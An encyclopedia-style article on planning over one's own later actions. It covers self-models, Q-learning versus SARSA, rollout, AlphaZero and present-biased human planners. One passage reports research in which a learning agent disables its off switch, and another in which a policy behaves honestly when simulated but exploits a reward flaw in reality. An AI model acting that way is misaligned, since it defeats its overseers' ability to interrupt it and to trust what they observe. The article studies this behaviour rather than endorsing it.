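# Planning over one's own future actions and predicting one's later choices

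## What it means to plan over one's own later actions

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by working out what it will lead to, including the agent's own later choices. Whether a chess move is good depends on the moves the player finds afterwards, and a savings account only pays off for someone who leaves the money in it. So a planner has to assume, predict or decide in advance what it will do later.

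On Friday, a student finishes an essay that would earn 60 marks. She can hand it in or ask for an extension to Monday, which carries a 10-mark penalty. If she takes the extension, she must then choose over the weekend whether to revise the essay, which would raise it to 80 marks before the penalty, or leave it alone.

| Friday | Weekend | Final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Hand it in | no choice left | 60 |
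| Ask for the extension | Revise | 80 − 10 = 70 |
| Ask for the extension | Leave it alone | 60 − 10 = 50 |

She should ask for the extension if she will revise the essay, and hand it in now if she won't. If she will revise with probability *p*, the extension gives her 50 + 20*p* marks on average, which is more than the 60 she would get by handing it in now only when *p* is above one half. She can know the marking scheme perfectly and still not know what to do on Friday, because she doesn't know whether she will revise.

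### Policies, values and models

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in every situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy over the agent's whole history of observations and actions, since an agent that sees only part of its surroundings may need memory. The student's policy has two entries, one for Friday and one for the weekend.

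A value function gives the expected total reward from a situation onwards, given a policy for acting from then on. For a policy π and a situation *s* that includes everything relevant from the past, it obeys a recursive formula:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

Here *r*(*s*,*a*) is the immediate reward for action *a*, and *p*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) is the chance that the action leads to situation *s′*. The value of a situation is the reward from the next step plus the value of the situation that follows, averaged over the agent's possible actions and their possible outcomes. After the last step the value is zero. The student's weekend is worth 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 + 20*p*. Subtracting the 10 marks for asking gives the 50 + 20*p* from before.

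The formula's transition probabilities come from a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions, and its action probabilities come from the policy. The world model takes an action as input, returning 80 for "revise" and 60 for "leave it alone". It doesn't predict which action the student will choose, and improving it wouldn't change that. The exception is a model that also covers the agent, such as the "universe model" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do.

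Backward induction solves a decision tree from its last choices to its first, using each later answer in the earlier ones. Over the weekend, revising the essay is worth 80 marks and leaving it alone is worth 60, so the weekend is worth 80. On Friday, the extension is therefore worth 80 − 10 = 70 marks, compared with 60 without it, so the student should ask for it. The procedure is sound, but it assumes that she will take the best option when the weekend comes. If she revises on only one weekend in three, the extension is worth about 57 marks, and following the advice lowers her mark by a little over three on average.

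### Five things an agent might forecast about itself

The student could forecast an action (she will revise), how well she will do (a mark of 64), whether she will succeed (the probability of reaching the 65 she needs for a scholarship), or a belief (by Saturday evening she will think the third section doesn't work). She could also have a self-concept, which is an idea of herself as a certain kind of system, such as a procrastinator or simply a human being with a deadline.

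It is easy to run these together, but an agent can have some of them without the others. A record of her last ten extensions might show an average of 64 marks without showing on which weekends she worked. That's a usable value estimate with no forecast of any action in it. Expected marks and the chance of success also differ. When *p* is exactly one half, both Friday options average 60 marks, yet only the extension gives her any chance at the scholarship. (The two coincide if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.)

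None of the other four forecasts requires a self-concept. The clearest example is a robot planner from He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*. An upper level proposes a subgoal, and the level below searches for a way to reach it. Earlier designs gave the upper level a coarse world model, which predicts how the scene changes under abstract actions, but the lower level often could not reach the subgoals it was given. He and colleagues instead trained a network, which they call a self-model, to predict where the lower level will end up when it pursues a given subgoal. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long manipulation tasks in simulation, the planner succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 27.4% when the upper level used a world model with the same search and practice budget.

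The forecast helped the planner only after the network was trained on attempts the robot had actually carried out, including failures. The network was first trained on demonstrations, which always reach their goals, so it predicted that the robot would reach any subgoal from anywhere. The steps in between therefore made no difference to the predicted result, and the upper level might as well have passed down the final goal. With this forecast, the planner succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for a planner with no upper level.

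This "self-model" is arguably also partly a model of the world. When a cup blocks a drawer, the robot falls short because of the cup as much as because of its own search. One test on a real arm better separates the agent from its surroundings. The experimenters halved the largest action available to the lowest level, without changing the physics, and gave every method two rounds of practice. The planner with the self-model then completed 11 of 20 peg insertions, and the best rival completed 5. Twenty trials is a small sample, but this is the pattern to expect when only the agent has changed.

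Roboticists usually use "self-model" to mean a model of the robot's body. Planning calls for a broader sense, in which a self-model is anything in a system that carries information about the system's own behaviour, from a single success estimate to a full copy of its policy. A self-model can be as simple as the module in the agent from *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026), which compresses 96 numbers describing the agent's internal state into 16, then uses those 16 to predict what the 96 will be five steps later. The internal states hold whatever the agent has retained from its observations, though they are not quite beliefs. Nothing in the module marks the numbers as the agent's own, and the same network could predict another agent's states just as well.

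Language models are a harder case because they also produce sentences about themselves. Some tests in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) only require a model to forecast its own responses. In one, the model predicts the first, second or third word of the answer it would give to a question. In another, it predicts the probabilities it would put on two courses of action after reasoning through an ethical dilemma step by step. Good performance on tasks like these doesn't establish much self-awareness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same behaviour. The paper attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, and doesn't take it as proof that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

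Even an accurate self-report may be only a stored fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, with random weights on five attributes of each option. The models' reports of those weights correlated with the weights behind their choices (*r* = .54 and .50), while the reports of models without the fine-tuning did not (.10 and −.01). This rules out guessing from common sense, but fine-tuning may simply have given the models a new fact about their preferences, which they could look up without monitoring any decision. Self-descriptions can also be poor predictors of behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests them against behaviour across different contexts, concludes that what language models say about themselves is generic, and finds no improvement in more capable models.

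### Planning, predicting and intending

A student who says "I'll revise over the weekend" can mean three things. She may have planned it, meaning she has settled on revising as the thing to do. She may be predicting it, as she might predict rain. Or she may intend it, meaning she is set to do it and will start on Saturday unless something makes her reconsider.

Software can visibly separate a plan from its execution. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), a plan records the system's current belief, a selected sequence of actions, and the states the system expects to pass through. A separate component, the actor, then picks each concrete action with the plan as one of its inputs, so the plan doesn't determine whether the actor will follow the sequence.

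The distinction between intending and predicting owes most to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by the justification a speaker would give. If a student says she is going to revise "because the third section is weak," she gives a reason for revising and so expresses an intention, whereas "because I always panic by Saturday" is evidence that she will revise. Anscombe's best-known illustration is a shopper with a list, followed by a detective who writes down whatever goes into the basket. As Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on her work, when the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. Similarly, if a student means to revise but spends Saturday in bed, her mistake is in what she did.

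People can intend to do something without believing they will, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the case of someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing how forgetful he is, doesn't believe he will. A person can also believe she is about to trip over a step without intending to. Some philosophers dispute the first case and hold that intending to do something always involves believing that one will. They then have to explain what entitles a person to the belief, since people don't usually decide by weighing evidence about what they will do. Paul Grice held that a belief about one's own future actions needs enough evidence beforehand, and that without this requirement decision would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". He thought people infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know of their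 abilities.

Whoever is right about that, people's predictions about what they will do seem to limit what they can intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mildly nasty toxin the following afternoon. The money arrives before the time for drinking, so by the afternoon the person has no reason to drink. Anyone who foresees this will be confident that they won't drink, and presumably can't form the intention. Intentions also affect predictions. On Michael Bratman's account, intentions control conduct and tend to persist without being reconsidered, so a student who has formed one has some grounds to raise her estimate of *p*.

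The student has to fill in the tree's weekend box before choosing on Friday. A naive planner fills it with what it now plans to do, and a sophisticated planner fills it with what it predicts it will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses Ulysses to show how much the two can differ. He would most like to sail past the Sirens unbound and go home, but he predicts that their song would make him stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

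### Must a planner model itself, and how finely?

The first question is whether a planner that is competent over many steps must model its own later behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result about the environment. Any agent whose performance stays within a fixed margin of the best possible, across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, must have learned a model that predicts how its environment responds to actions. The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment fully, and it shows how to extract the model from the agent's policy. The result leaves open whether the agent also needs a model of its own later choices.

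The question of whether a system plans over its own later actions is interesting only if planning means that, at the first step, something in the system carries information about the later steps and affects the first one. Without that requirement, the answer could be yes for any agent, even a thermostat, because its policy already fixes what it will do in each later situation. Researchers who look inside trained networks search for a version of this that they call latent planning, an internal representation of a later output that causally shapes the outputs before it.

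The second question is how coarse such a model can be. Nobody can run backward induction on a large tree, since thirty options at each of ten steps give about 590 trillion paths. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) studies trees that a decision-maker has cut short, putting a number at each cut in place of the consequences beyond it, and notes that the search algorithms in recent chess programs rely on evaluations of this kind. In chess, that number replaces every later move by both sides, including the program's own. Zhu observes that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. For the student's purpose on Friday, the model need only show whether *p* is above or below one half.

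One bit per option is no longer enough if the tree changes slightly. Suppose she could also ask for a one-day extension, with a 5-mark penalty, and would revise with probability *q* if she had only the one day. That option is worth 55 + 20*q*. If both extensions are better than handing the essay in, she has to know whether *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.25 to choose between them, which means knowing how her habits change with the time available.

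## What a planner can assume about its own later actions

A planner that can't trace all its later choices has to make a simpler assumption about them. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) gives a small example in which the first step depends on that assumption. A runner in a mountain race chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, and each trail forks once. On the ridge, the upper branch leads quickly to the finish and the lower one ends in a chasm. In the forest, both branches reach the finish slowly. A fast finish always wins the prize, and a slow one wins it three times in four. The paper compares a runner who expects to pick a branch at random with one who expects to pick well. The table adds two assumptions between these.

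| What the runner assumes about the fork | Chance of the prize by the ridge | Chance by the forest | Trail chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play: a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.75 | Forest |
| A fixed habit: always turn downhill | 0 | 0.75 | Forest |
| The current policy: turn uphill nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.75 | Ridge |
| Optimal play: always turn the right way | 1 | 0.75 | Ridge |

The ridge is the better choice if the runner will take the upper branch more than three times in four. A planner can assume random play or optimal play without knowing anything about itself. For random play it only needs a list of its possible actions, and for optimal play it needs a world model and enough computing time for backward induction. The middle rows take some self-knowledge. A fixed habit is a rule that stays the same whatever the agent learns, such as a heuristic that an engineer wrote in advance. The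 current policy is the agent's own rule as it stands today, so a forecast that relies on it goes out of date as the agent improves. (Sequence models that choose actions by conditioning on success can also expect poor later play, because they treat their later actions as if they came from the training data.)

### Assuming that one will choose best

Many planning algorithms make the assumption in the last row. It enters through the Bellman optimality equation, which defines the value *Q*\*(*s*,*a*) of taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting optimally from then on:

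$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula for the value of a given policy averages over the actions the policy might take next. The optimality equation instead takes the maximum over the available actions, which amounts to predicting that the planner will choose the best action when it gets there.

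An agent that acts on these values usually makes the prediction true, because in *s′* it again takes the action with the highest value. This requires that its preferences in *s′* match its current ones, that the action it picks is the one that happens, and that all the actions considered in the maximum are still available. The student from the essay example fails the first condition if by Saturday she would rather stay in bed than have the extra marks.

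The agent also needs to know which action is best. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about one point in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, so a planner that takes the maximum expects a gain even though every action is worth zero. Learning algorithms that take a maximum in their updates overvalue such situations, and early in training they choose actions that lead to them.

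### When the chosen action isn't the one that happens

A well-known example of unreliable execution is cliff walking, a textbook task from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. An agent crosses a grid whose lower edge is a cliff. It loses 1 point for each move, and stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and returns it to the start. To explore while it learns, the agent makes one move in ten in a random direction.

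Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning and SARSA, two algorithms that, after each move, shift the value of the action just taken towards a target made up of the reward and the value of what comes next. Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*,*a′*), which takes the value of the best next action. SARSA uses *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*,*a′*), where *a′* is the action the agent takes next, even if it was chosen at random.

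In the cliff-walking task, Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge and would be best for an agent that never moved at random. Because this agent explores by sometimes moving at random, it falls off the edge in roughly a quarter of its crossings on the usual twelve-square-wide grid. SARSA's values include those falls, so it learns a longer route further from the cliff. During training, SARSA loses roughly 25 points per crossing and Q-learning loses roughly 50. If exploration gradually fades to nothing, both algorithms end up with the edge route, because the agent then always takes the action with the highest estimated value, as Q-learning assumes.

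The two algorithms get the same information about the grid and differ only in what they assume about the agent's next move. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise the problem to any process that changes an action between the policy and the environment, such as a supervisor stepping in or a motor being damaged. They prove that solutions to the Bellman optimality equation are the same whatever the process does, since the equation has no term for it. An agent that learns from this equation acts as if nothing ever altered its actions.

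One test uses a small grid with a bottle of whisky on the way to the goal. Moving onto the bottle earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment often replaces the agent's moves with random ones. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning goes to the whisky. SARSA's behaviour depends on a detail of its learning target that makes no difference in ordinary tasks. If the target uses an action drawn from the unmodified policy ("virtual SARSA"), the agent also goes to the bottle. If the target uses the action that actually reached the environment ("empirical SARSA"), the agent avoids it. The behaviour therefore depends on which later action the algorithm uses in its forecast. Earlier researchers had attributed the contrast between Q-learning and SARSA to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, but that can't be the explanation, because both versions of SARSA do.

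A designer doesn't always want a more accurate forecast. In another task, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. Q-learning and virtual SARSA leave the switch alone, while empirical SARSA, which takes the interruptions into account, disables it.

Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which the supervisor's response depends on the agent's policy. The agent chooses to do a job either in simulation or in reality. Doing the job honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent picks reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy and aborts the run, with a 3-point penalty, if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. Q-learning picks reality, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught every time. Empirical SARSA accounts for the abort, so it picks simulation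 and exploits the flaw there for 1 point. It treats the supervisor's response as fixed and doesn't account for how behaving differently in simulation would change it. An evolutionary algorithm, which scores whole policies by their total reward, finds the highest-scoring policy, which is to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

When others react to an agent's policy, a consistent forecast of the agent's own actions may not exist. Langlois and Everitt describe an environment that replaces one action with a worse one only when the policy picks the original action with certainty. In that environment, no policy is greedy with respect to its own empirical values.

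### When an action takes away later choices

The forum post *World-models containing self-models* describes a planner that goes wrong because it can no longer choose its later actions freely. The planner learns a model that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action. It then searches a tree of possible action sequences and starts on the best one. One action gives a moderately large reward but forces the planner to take a null action, which does nothing, for the rest of the episode.

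Suppose an episode has ten steps, an ordinary step earns 1 point, and the trap earns 5. The search values the trap at 5 + 9 = 14 points and ordinary play at 10, so the agent takes the trap, then takes only null actions and ends up with 5. More experience doesn't help, because a world model doesn't predict actions. It learns what situation follows the trap and a lot about null actions, but never that the agent will take them. The tree search still tries every action at every step.

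The post proposes a second model that predicts the next situation from the current one alone, so its predictions reflect what the agent tends to do there. The planner would use the original model for the action under consideration and the second model for the steps after it. A commenter objected that the second model only picks up regularities in behaviour and can't reason about the agent's program. An agent is also limited in how much of itself it can simulate. If it considers every hypothesis up to *l* bits long and runs each for *t* steps, it needs about 2<sup>*l*</sup>*t* steps, and a hypothesis that gets only *t* steps can't reproduce that computation. The author agreed that these were real problems. A coarse regularity is enough for the trap, though, because "after this, I do nothing" is easy to learn.

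Recording actions differently would solve part of this problem. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the experimenter recorded the action the agent chose rather than the action that happened. The world model would then cover the drunken stumbling as part of how the world responds. This works as long as the interference depends only on the situation and what the policy does there, but not if it depends on the whole policy, as it does with the supervisor who runs a simulation.

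### Why it can be safe to expect too little of oneself

The post's second model predicts that the agent will keep behaving as it has so far. This is too pessimistic for an agent that plans at every step, because it will plan again at the next step and may do better. A planner can still safely rely on such a forecast.

Take any base policy μ, however poor. At each step, the agent works out what every available action would lead to if μ took over afterwards, and picks the best. Control engineers call this rollout, and *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the standard version, in which the cost of following the base policy stands in for the optimal cost. The resulting policy, written μ̃, satisfies

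$$V^{\tilde\mu}(s)\;\ge\;\max_{a}Q^{\mu}(s,a)\;\ge\;V^{\mu}(s)$$

The proof works backwards from the end. At the last step, μ̃ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it can't do worse than μ. Now suppose that μ̃ does at least as well as μ from the next step onwards. At the current step, μ̃ picks the action that would be best if μ took over afterwards, which is at least as good as what μ would have done. μ̃ then carries on instead of μ, and by supposition does at least as well. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) gives an induction of this kind for systems that generate text.

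The middle term is the planner's own forecast, so the agent always does at least as well as it expected to. A runner who tosses a coin at every fork, including the choice of trail, wins the prize five times in eight. With one step of lookahead on that policy, the runner takes the forest trail and wins three times in four. This is still short of the best result, but under the new policy the runner would also turn uphill on the ridge. A second round of lookahead from this new policy therefore gives the ridge a value of 1, and the runner chooses it.

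Pessimism about its own later actions can lead a planner to reject good options. A student who revises on one weekend in three expects about 57 marks if she takes an extension, so she hands the essay in now for 60. If she would also have looked ahead on Saturday, she would have revised, and the extension would have earned her 70.

The guarantee requires the forecasts to be the values of a policy the agent could follow. Forecasts that are merely too low can still lead to the wrong choice. If two extensions are worth 57 and 63 marks and the student forecasts 50 and 45, both forecasts are too low and she still picks the worse extension. The planner also has to know exactly how the environment responds, as *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) stresses. Searching more steps ahead before switching to the base policy does not always improve the result, although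 *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* describes the known counterexamples as artificial and apparently rare.

In practice, the gain from a single step is often large. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes this to a link with Newton's method, which solves equations quickly by repeated approximation. For systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, it finds that the gain depends fairly little on the base policy.

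### How errors in the forecast add up

Suppose a planner expects to follow policy π̂ but will follow π. In every situation, the probabilities that π and π̂ give to any set of actions differ by at most ε. Rewards lie between 0 and *r*<sub>max</sub>, so no value can exceed *r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ). Let Δ be the largest gap in any situation between the value the planner forecasts and the value it will get.

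At the current step, the agent departs from the forecast with probability at most ε, and a departure can cost at most everything still to come. After that step, the agent is in a new situation where the gap is again at most Δ, discounted once. So

$$\Delta\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

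*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reaches the same expression with a weaker requirement. It limits the average difference between the two policies over the situations that one of them visits, rather than the difference in every situation. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves the result for an agent that imitates an expert, with an extra factor of two because it allows negative rewards.

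The horizon, or the number of steps that matter, is roughly 1/(1 − γ), so the possible error grows with the square of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps. If each step earns at most 1 point, a forecast that is wrong 1% of the time can be off by up to 100 points. That is the most the agent could ever earn, so the bound is uninformative.

Whether the error gets that large depends on how much reward the agent loses when it slips. If a slip ends all later rewards, as when a climber falls, the agent earns about 50 points instead of the 100 it forecast. If a slip loses only that step's point, the agent earns 99. A self-model therefore needs to be most accurate about the mistakes the agent can't undo.

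A wrong value is harmless if the best action still ranks highest. Otherwise, losses can add up because the agent may choose badly at every step. Acting greedily on values within α of the optimal ones loses at most 2γα/(1 − γ), a known result that *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) generalises to risk-sensitive planners. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this bound is 198α. The bound is much tighter when the values belong to an actual policy. By the rollout inequality, greedy choices then do at least as well as that policy, which is itself within α of the optimum, so the loss is at most α.

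### How often random play is good enough

A planner can often rank its first steps correctly by assuming that all its later actions will be random, even though this is about the worst forecast a competent agent could make of itself. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured how often this works in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They enumerated every situation in 155 deterministic environments from standard benchmarks (67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen suite and 33 small grid worlds). Some environments had more than 100 million situations. This let them calculate the exact value of every action, assuming all later actions were random.

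In 104 of the 155 environments, a planner can act optimally by always taking the action that would have the highest value if all its later actions were random. These environments also tend to be easier to learn. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of them, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty by way of a simple algorithm. It tries every sequence of *k* actions, follows each with *m* random continuations to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. Then it does the same at the next step. With *A* actions to choose from, each decision takes *A*<sup>*k*</sup>*m* trials. The effective horizon is the exponent when one writes this number as a power of *A*, for the cheapest settings that find an optimal policy at least half the time:

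$$H=\min_{k}\,\big(k+\log_{A}m_{k}\big)$$

Here *m<sub>k</sub>* is the number of continuations needed at depth *k*. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, random continuations almost never find it, and *H* is about as long as the whole episode. If every correct action earns a point, *H* is small, even when all the points come at the end, because random continuations run to the end of the episode. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, *H* is at most 10.2. PPO solves that task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst case for a task of that length is about 10<sup>25</sup> steps.

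Across the benchmark, the number of steps predicted from *H* had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed. The environments are deterministic, and the researchers shortened some episodes to keep the enumeration manageable, with none longer than 200 steps. The measure also doesn't account for generalisation, where learning from one situation helps an agent in another. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to environments with chance events.

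For one class of problems, an agent can provably choose well by valuing each action as if its later actions will be random. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers deterministic trees in which no two paths ever meet and each path ends in success or failure. A language model solving a maths problem fits this description because each word it writes adds a branch and a checker marks the final answer right or wrong. The random-play value of an action is the chance that a random continuation ends in success, so it is above zero exactly when success is still possible. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value will therefore succeed if success was possible at the start. The theorem doesn't cover the mountain race, where a slow finish is worth three quarters of a prize, because the runner has to weigh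 a good result against a better one.

He and colleagues built a training method on the theorem. It beat existing methods on competition maths problems by 8.2 percentage points with one attempt per problem, and by 16.8 points with 256 attempts. The method represents its values through the parameters of a pretrained model, which already favours sensible continuations, so the results don't show that truly random text would be a usable guide.

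### Learning to predict one's own search

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, starts from nearly random play and replaces it with an ever better forecast of its own choices. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, *P*(*s*,*a*), and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, the program searches several hundred lines of play. At every position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest score

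$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where *Q* is the average result of the lines that went through the move so far, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*,*a*) count visits to the position and the move, and *c* is a constant. The network's probabilities steer the search at first, and the results take over as visits accumulate. When a line reaches a new position, the network's estimate of the result stands in for the rest of the game. The program then picks its move according to how often the search visited each one.

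AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the share of search visits each move received, and its estimated result towards the actual result. The network thus learns to predict, without searching, which move the program would choose after searching. The estimated result is also a prediction about the program's own play, because the program uses search to choose the moves for both sides.

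Training a network on the results of its own searches works much like repeated rollout. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone, the network learns to predict those moves, and the next search starts from the improved network. In each search, the planner assumes it will choose carefully inside the search tree and follow its current policy beyond it. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) study the general case in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. They prove that planning optimally within a limited set of situations, and using the current policy's values everywhere else, gives at least the value of a single step of lookahead and at most the value of the best possible revision of the policy within those situations.

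MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, does the same without being given the rules of the game. It learns its own model of how positions change and searches using that model. During training, the network takes a position and the next few actions the program played, and predicts the reward, the estimated result and the move probabilities after each action. The training target for the move probabilities several steps ahead is the result of the search the program ran when it reached that position. So MuZero learns to predict the results of its later searches, given the actions in between. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent, does not search at all.

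The guarantee of improvement holds only when the values are exact, and in these programs they are estimates. A search that trusts them fully can teach the network a worse move. Oren and colleagues derive an update that trusts each estimate in proportion to its reliability:

$$\pi'(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\tau^{2}}{\tau^{2}+\sigma_a^{2}}\cdot\hat A(a)\right)$$

Here *Â*(*a*) is how much better the action appears to be than the current policy's average, σ<sub>*a*</sub> is the typical error of that estimate, τ is how much actions typically differ in value, and β sets how closely the update keeps to the current policy. If the estimate for an action is very noisy, the fraction is close to zero and the action's apparent advantage has little effect on the update. The update improved overall performance in experiments that included a variant of AlphaZero playing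 chess and 9×9 Go.

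## Naive and sophisticated planning when preferences change over time

A chess program has the same goal at move forty as at move one, so its plan can rely on later moves serving its present aim. People often can't rely on their later choices in this way. The economist Robert Strotz raised the problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956). He imagined someone who has a fixed stock to consume over a lifetime and chooses the plan that looks best today. In general, this person won't keep to the plan if they are free to reconsider it later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

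A person who weights future pleasures by how far off they are may later revise their plans. Let λ(*n*) be the weight on a pleasure *n* days away, with λ(0) = 1. Today, a pleasure on day *n* + 1 counts λ(*n* + 1)/λ(*n*) times as much as the same pleasure on day *n*. When day *n* arrives, this ratio becomes λ(1)/λ(0). The plan is safe from revision only if the two ratios are equal for every *n*. Each weight is then the same multiple δ of the one before, so λ(*n*) = δ<sup>*n*</sup>. This is exponential discounting, the only weighting based solely on delay that keeps plans stable.

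Human preferences don't seem to fit it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, offer a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, they suggest, virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but on 1 April most people would put the work off. Economists usually model this with the β-δ formula, which gives a person's preferences in period *t*:

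$$U_t=u_t+\beta\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T}\delta^{\,\tau-t}u_\tau$$

Here *u*<sub>τ</sub> is the pleasure or (if negative) the cost felt in period τ, and δ is the ordinary discount factor. The present-bias factor β, between 0 and 1, scales down everything in the future. Two consecutive future periods trade off at the rate δ, but the present and the next period trade off at βδ. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the eight hours on 15 April feel like four on 1 April, so the person waits. In February both dates are in the future, so β cancels out and the person prefers seven hours to eight.

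### Strotz's mistake and Pollak's correction

Strotz described two ways a person could deal with changing preferences. One is to commit in advance, as Strotz did by taking a nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments and giving up the interest. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to find "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". A person who does this is a sophisticated planner. A naive planner does neither and revises the plan at every step.

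But Strotz's solution for the consistent planner was wrong. He argued that such a person should replace the true discount weights with the exponential curve that falls at the same rate at the present moment. In his derivation, the planner can only rearrange consumption within the next instant, with the total for that instant fixed. This omits the main decision of how much to leave to later selves, who will spend it in their own way.

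In *Consistent Planning* (1968), Robert Pollak corrected the error by using backward induction, starting from what the last self would do with any amount left to it. For example, a planner might have twelve slices of cake to eat over three days, with β = 1/2, δ = 1, and each day's satisfaction equal to the logarithm of the slices eaten that day. A naive planner eats six slices on the first day and expects to eat three on each of the other days, but on the second day it prefers to eat four and leave two. A sophisticated planner also eats six on the first day, but it foresees that it will eat four on the second day and two on the third.

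The two planners make different forecasts but take the same first step. Under logarithmic utility, the way the second self divides the remainder only adds a constant to its value, so it gives the first self no reason to leave more or less. Pollak showed that the two planners always agree when utility is logarithmic. Their shared path differs from the one Strotz's rule gives, so the rule was wrong.

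Encarnacion, in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*, objects that Pollak's plan is stable only because it restricts what later selves may do, which amounts to the commitment that Strotz had ruled out. But the restriction is a prediction of what later selves will choose. The second self could leave three slices for the third day, but the first self expects it to leave two because that is how many the second self will want to leave.

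Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, show which planner saves more when utility is not logarithmic. They use the utility *c*<sup>1−θ</sup>/(1 − θ), where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption and θ = 1 gives the logarithm. Whatever the discount weights, a sophisticated planner saves at least as large a share of its wealth as a naive one when θ is above 1, and at most as large a share when θ is below 1. In the cake example with θ = 1/2, the sophisticated planner saves 31% on the first day and the naive one 33%. With θ = 2, the sophisticated planner saves 58.9% and the naive one 58.6%.

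A planner who foresees that a later self will overspend has a reason to save less, because the later self will divide the savings badly, and a reason to save more, because otherwise too little will be left for the last day. The second reason outweighs the first when the planner cares enough about spreading spending evenly over time. This result no longer holds when wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited, because the fraction that later selves spend then depends on how much the planner leaves them.

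### A chore and a treat

When someone's only choice is when to do something, correctly predicting their own later choices can help or hurt them a great deal. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main examples, a cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday (worth 3), then a good one (5), a great one (8) and the best one (13) on the next three Saturdays. In the first example, someone must miss one of the films to write a report, which brings the same later reward whichever Saturday they write it. In the second, they have a coupon for a single film and must choose which to see. Both examples use β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

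| Planner | Writes the report | Uses the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent (β = 1) | Saturday 1, missing a film worth 3 | Saturday 4, for a film worth 13 |
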